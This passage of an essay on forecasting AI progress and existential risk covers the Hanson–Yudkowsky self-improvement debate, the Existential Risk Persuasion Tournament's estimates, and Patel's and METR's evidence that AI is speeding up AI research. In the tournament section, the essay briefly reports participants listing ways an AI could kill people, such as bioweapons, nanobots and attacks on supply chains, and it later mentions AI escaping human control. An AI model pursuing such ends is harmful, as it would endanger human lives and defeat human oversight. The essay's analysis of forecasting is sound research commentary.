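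His list also includes "foxy aggregation", which means using several methods and averaging their answers, with weights chosen by intuition. He gives the example of someone who finds a model compelling but assigns it only 50% weight "to stay foxy". The other 50% must then go to something else, such as a gut feeling that nobody has examined. If the model's estimate is 80% and the gut estimate is 10%, the result is 45%.

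Kokotajlo says that mixing outside and inside views by intuition is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments. He is right about weighting the views by intuition, although the tournament's training did teach people to average several estimates. He thinks each method on his lists is useful in some situations, but he wants people to say which one they are using so that others can judge it.

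### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these methods in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They were debating whether an AI that could improve its own design would quickly surpass the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI that became better at designing AI would use its new skill to improve itself again, and he compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement makes k further improvements possible on average. If k is below 1, the expected total, including the first improvement, is 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Nobody could measure k in 2008, and a small error in estimating it could change the forecast from a modest boost to an explosion.

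Hanson relied on economics and the history of growth. Human output took roughly 250,000 years to double among hunters, 1,000 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson therefore expected dramatic change too, but he thought it would spread through the whole economy as firms traded and copied one another's innovations. He did not expect one project to overtake everyone else.

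Hanson's argument sounds more like the outside view, but it rests on two earlier jumps in growth, which are too few for a reference class by Kokotajlo's standard. Yudkowsky replied that past growth rates are a poor guide when a new kind of mind is causing the growth. He also thought that reasoning from the mechanism could support only broad conclusions, not dates. Each man drew most of his forecast from a theory he already favoured, so Tetlock's finding is a reason to trust both forecasts less.

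Later developments fit parts of each theory. Large companies with vast computing power built the leading AI systems, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's idea that a small project would race ahead. But Hanson thought software copies of human brains would probably come first, and AI now speeds up AI research, as Yudkowsky expected. The debate produced few dated probabilities, so Brier scores can't be used to compare the two men's accuracy. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), the firm planned to return to the question with a new panel in October 2026.

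### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, asked two groups in a forecasting tournament to put numbers on such disagreements. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on forecasts of existential risk is slow and that early signs of distant outcomes are hard to find.

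The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers offered money for explanations that persuaded others. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for accuracy until then, so the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

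The table shows median estimates for AI from a post by Rose Hadshar and the institute. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. About 30 AI experts answered.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
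| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 were about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. The groups disagreed less about nuclear war.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI able to replace human labour exists by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement must have been about what such an AI would do.

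Some of the teams' arguments for higher risk resemble the detailed scenarios that inflated the estimates of Tetlock's foxes. The teams listed ways AI could kill people, including nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. Arguments for lower risk included the difficulty of reaching millions of people in remote places and the likelihood that humans would fight back.

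There is also some reason to doubt the exact size of such small probabilities. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, who were either used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject, but nobody had tested this.

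### Why neither group moved

After four months of discussion, with money on offer, neither group had moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be strange if people were carefully revising their beliefs in light of one another's evidence. It is easier to explain if people look mainly for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support of this explanation, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

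Participants who commented on the announcement gave simpler explanations, saying that the reading took a long time, replies could take more than a week, and written comments were a poor way to discuss complicated disagreements. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which would have made their estimates higher than a typical expert's.

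The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They had eight weeks and could talk by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12% and the worried experts at 20%.

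This time the organisers asked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds as much as possible. Such questions are hard to find. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, which is equivalent to about 13 independent cues that each multiply the odds by 1.5. Few events before 2030, short of a disaster, could provide that much evidence.

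### Early results, and what they say about style

In 2025, the institute scored the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had been settled. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts did better on these benchmarks, but one cause, faster progress in language models, could explain all four results. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

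The organisers identified the experts by their publications and work history, and the superforecasters had earned that title through their forecasting records. Neither method selects for thinking style, so the two groups were not necessarily hedgehogs and foxes, even though one commenter thought they had disagreed mainly about whether to take the inside or the outside view of AI. In the earlier tournament, style correlated only weakly with accuracy, so a good record is weak evidence that someone is a fox. An AI expert may draw on a wide range of evidence, and a superforecaster may rely mainly on the rule that dramatic events rarely happen.

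The experts and superforecasters differed in other ways that could explain their forecasts. The experts knew more about AI. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. A comparison of styles would need people with similar knowledge and similar reasons for taking part.

Superforecasters' general reputation for beating experts does not help much in deciding between the groups either. A comment on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the best-known comparison used a special algorithm to combine the superforecasters' predictions but a thinly traded prediction market to combine the experts'. When both groups used markets, they did about equally well. Another commenter named forecasters with excellent records who gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster,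 though there were only a few of them and the commenter shared their view. In the 2025 results, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

### Patel's analogy with mathematics

In November 2026, Patel greatly shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still had a median date of 2040 for full automation when he appeared on Patel's podcast later that month.

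AI's rapid progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel thinks they improved so quickly because people and computers can check mathematical answers. A model can try a huge number of approaches, combine ideas from distant fields and find out which work.

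Patel argues that AI research has the same advantage, because a company can test whether a new method produces a better model. Much of the research also combines known ideas. Patel cites his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who believes that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If AI takes over this work, he expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Models would then gain abilities they now lack, such as learning a job through experience.

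The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking profound questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mainly wants a method that works, even if nobody can explain why.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also answers Cindy Wu, who wrote that the hard part of AI research is defining what to measure. A model can get better at a test without getting better at what the test was meant to measure. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that new methods tend to be useful far beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers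 invented the transformer for translation, and it later proved good at generating images.

Patel's answer to Ord is convincing within its limits, since AI has solved famous problems without the abilities Ord finds missing. His answer to Wu is weaker, because predicting text and playing games are good signs of general progress but don't measure everything a company needs from an employee. Results are also easier to check in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can check a finished proof with fairly little computation, while an AI experiment may need thousands of scarce chips, and a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can generate research ideas, but weaker evidence that companies can test them much faster.

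In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's main doubt is whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, given a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo, who took the other side, puts it above 50%.

The overall forecast can depend heavily on this one step. Suppose Patel's conclusion requires AI research to be as checkable as mathematics, AI to match the best researchers soon, faster research to continue despite limited computing power, and the gains to extend to other fields. If the third condition has a 20% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance, the overall chance is about 15%. If the third has a 70% chance, the overall chance is 51%. Two people who agree on the other three conditions can therefore end up as far apart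 as Erdil and Kokotajlo. These inputs are illustrative, and neither man gave figures for every step.

Patel does not fit the description of a hedgehog, nor Erdil that of a fox. Patel changed his mind a great deal, which hedgehogs seldom do. In September 2025, Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) had described him as increasingly pessimistic about whether models could learn on the job. Erdil is sceptical about one mechanism rather than AI in general. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online games store, and make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed.

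### Cues that share a cause

Besides the analogy, Patel cites *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it.

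If the doubling lasted and applied to every ability that matters, eight years of progress at the old pace would take four. That alone would bring Patel's earlier forecast forward to about 2030. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4 times the old pace, the same progress would take nearly six years. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check how METR reached its figure, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

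Patel mentions two more signs from the companies. Over the summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI coding help from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Forecasters also often cite the falling price of AI, the growth in computing power and AI's effects on the economy.

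| Cue | What mainly drives it |
|---|---|
| Results in mathematics | Skill at tasks with checkable answers |
| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | The same skill, measured on benchmarks |
| Use of AI by OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers | The same skill, plus how freely the companies spend |
| Falling price of a given level of ability | Better methods and better chips |
| Growth in computing power | Investment and the supply of chips |
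| Effects on the economy | Skill at ordinary jobs and how fast firms adopt AI |

The first three cues overlap heavily. A model that becomes better at tasks with checkable answers will solve more mathematical problems, do better on METR's benchmarks and be more useful to researchers who write code. Falling prices are partly separate from these, but some of the methods that make AI cheaper also make it more capable. Growth in computing power is more independent, although investors spend more on chips when they see impressive results.

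Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and treats the first five cues as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by 1.5. The probability rises to about 65%. If the five cues carry only as much information as two independent ones, it should rise only to 36%. In that case, a forecaster who arrives at 65% appears to have followed the fox's method more thoroughly but has mostly counted one development several times.

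Economic effects are the most useful cue to add because they test something different. Patel himself says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of the IT sector, which makes up about 1% of the economy. One of his readers, who uses AI at work every day, reported seeing nothing like the progress he described.

The signs on the other side, weak economic effects and disappointed users, could also both result from one cause, AI's inability to learn a job through experience. Patel accepts that today's models have this weakness but expects automated research to remove it. If he is right, the weakness explains why AI has had so little effect so far but is poor evidence about 2030. The forecast then depends again on whether AI can keep speeding up its own development, and more cues about the present are little help in judging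 that.

### How closely AI forecasting resembles Tetlock's study

Tetlock's result came from about 28,000 predictions, but three years after the persuasion tournament, only 38 of its questions had answers, few of them about AI. The next large group will not have answers until 2030. One question in that group is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

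AI also lacks stable base rates. In Tetlock's study, mechanical rules that predicted more of the same beat even the foxes. Such rules also beat individual forecasters in the persuasion tournament, but the institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have failed badly. Extending a trend makes more sense, but METR's estimate suggests that the trend has become steeper, at least at one company. A forecaster who extends the pace of 2024 could get very different dates from one who extends the pace of 2026.

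Tetlock's experts often waited years for an outcome, but someone forecasting AI can find out within months whether a new model passes a test. A forecaster who has underestimated several models in a row has good reason to expect more from the next. But this feedback only trains people to forecast test results, and can't show them how much weight to give an argument that AI will escape human control. People who make such long-range claims in public face the same temptation to tell a confident story as Tetlock's famous hedgehogs did.

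Forecasts about AI provide less independent evidence than the forecasts Tetlock studied, though the difference is one of degree. Many of his questions depended on one large event, the end of the Cold War, but he could compare forecasts about dozens of countries. A hedgehog whose theory happened to fit Poland would still have been tested on Canada. Most questions about AI depend on how quickly a few companies improve similar models. If progress is unexpectedly fast, everyone who predicted it will look good on nearly all the questions, whether they reasoned from one theory or from many cues.

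The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo will provide a small test. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55%, he considers this outcome 2.75 times as likely as Erdil does, and Erdil considers its not happening about 1.8 times as likely as Kokotajlo does. Either result would be a reason to trust one of them a little more, but the evidence would only be about as strong as the evidence a single toss of heads gives that a coin is two-headed rather than fair.
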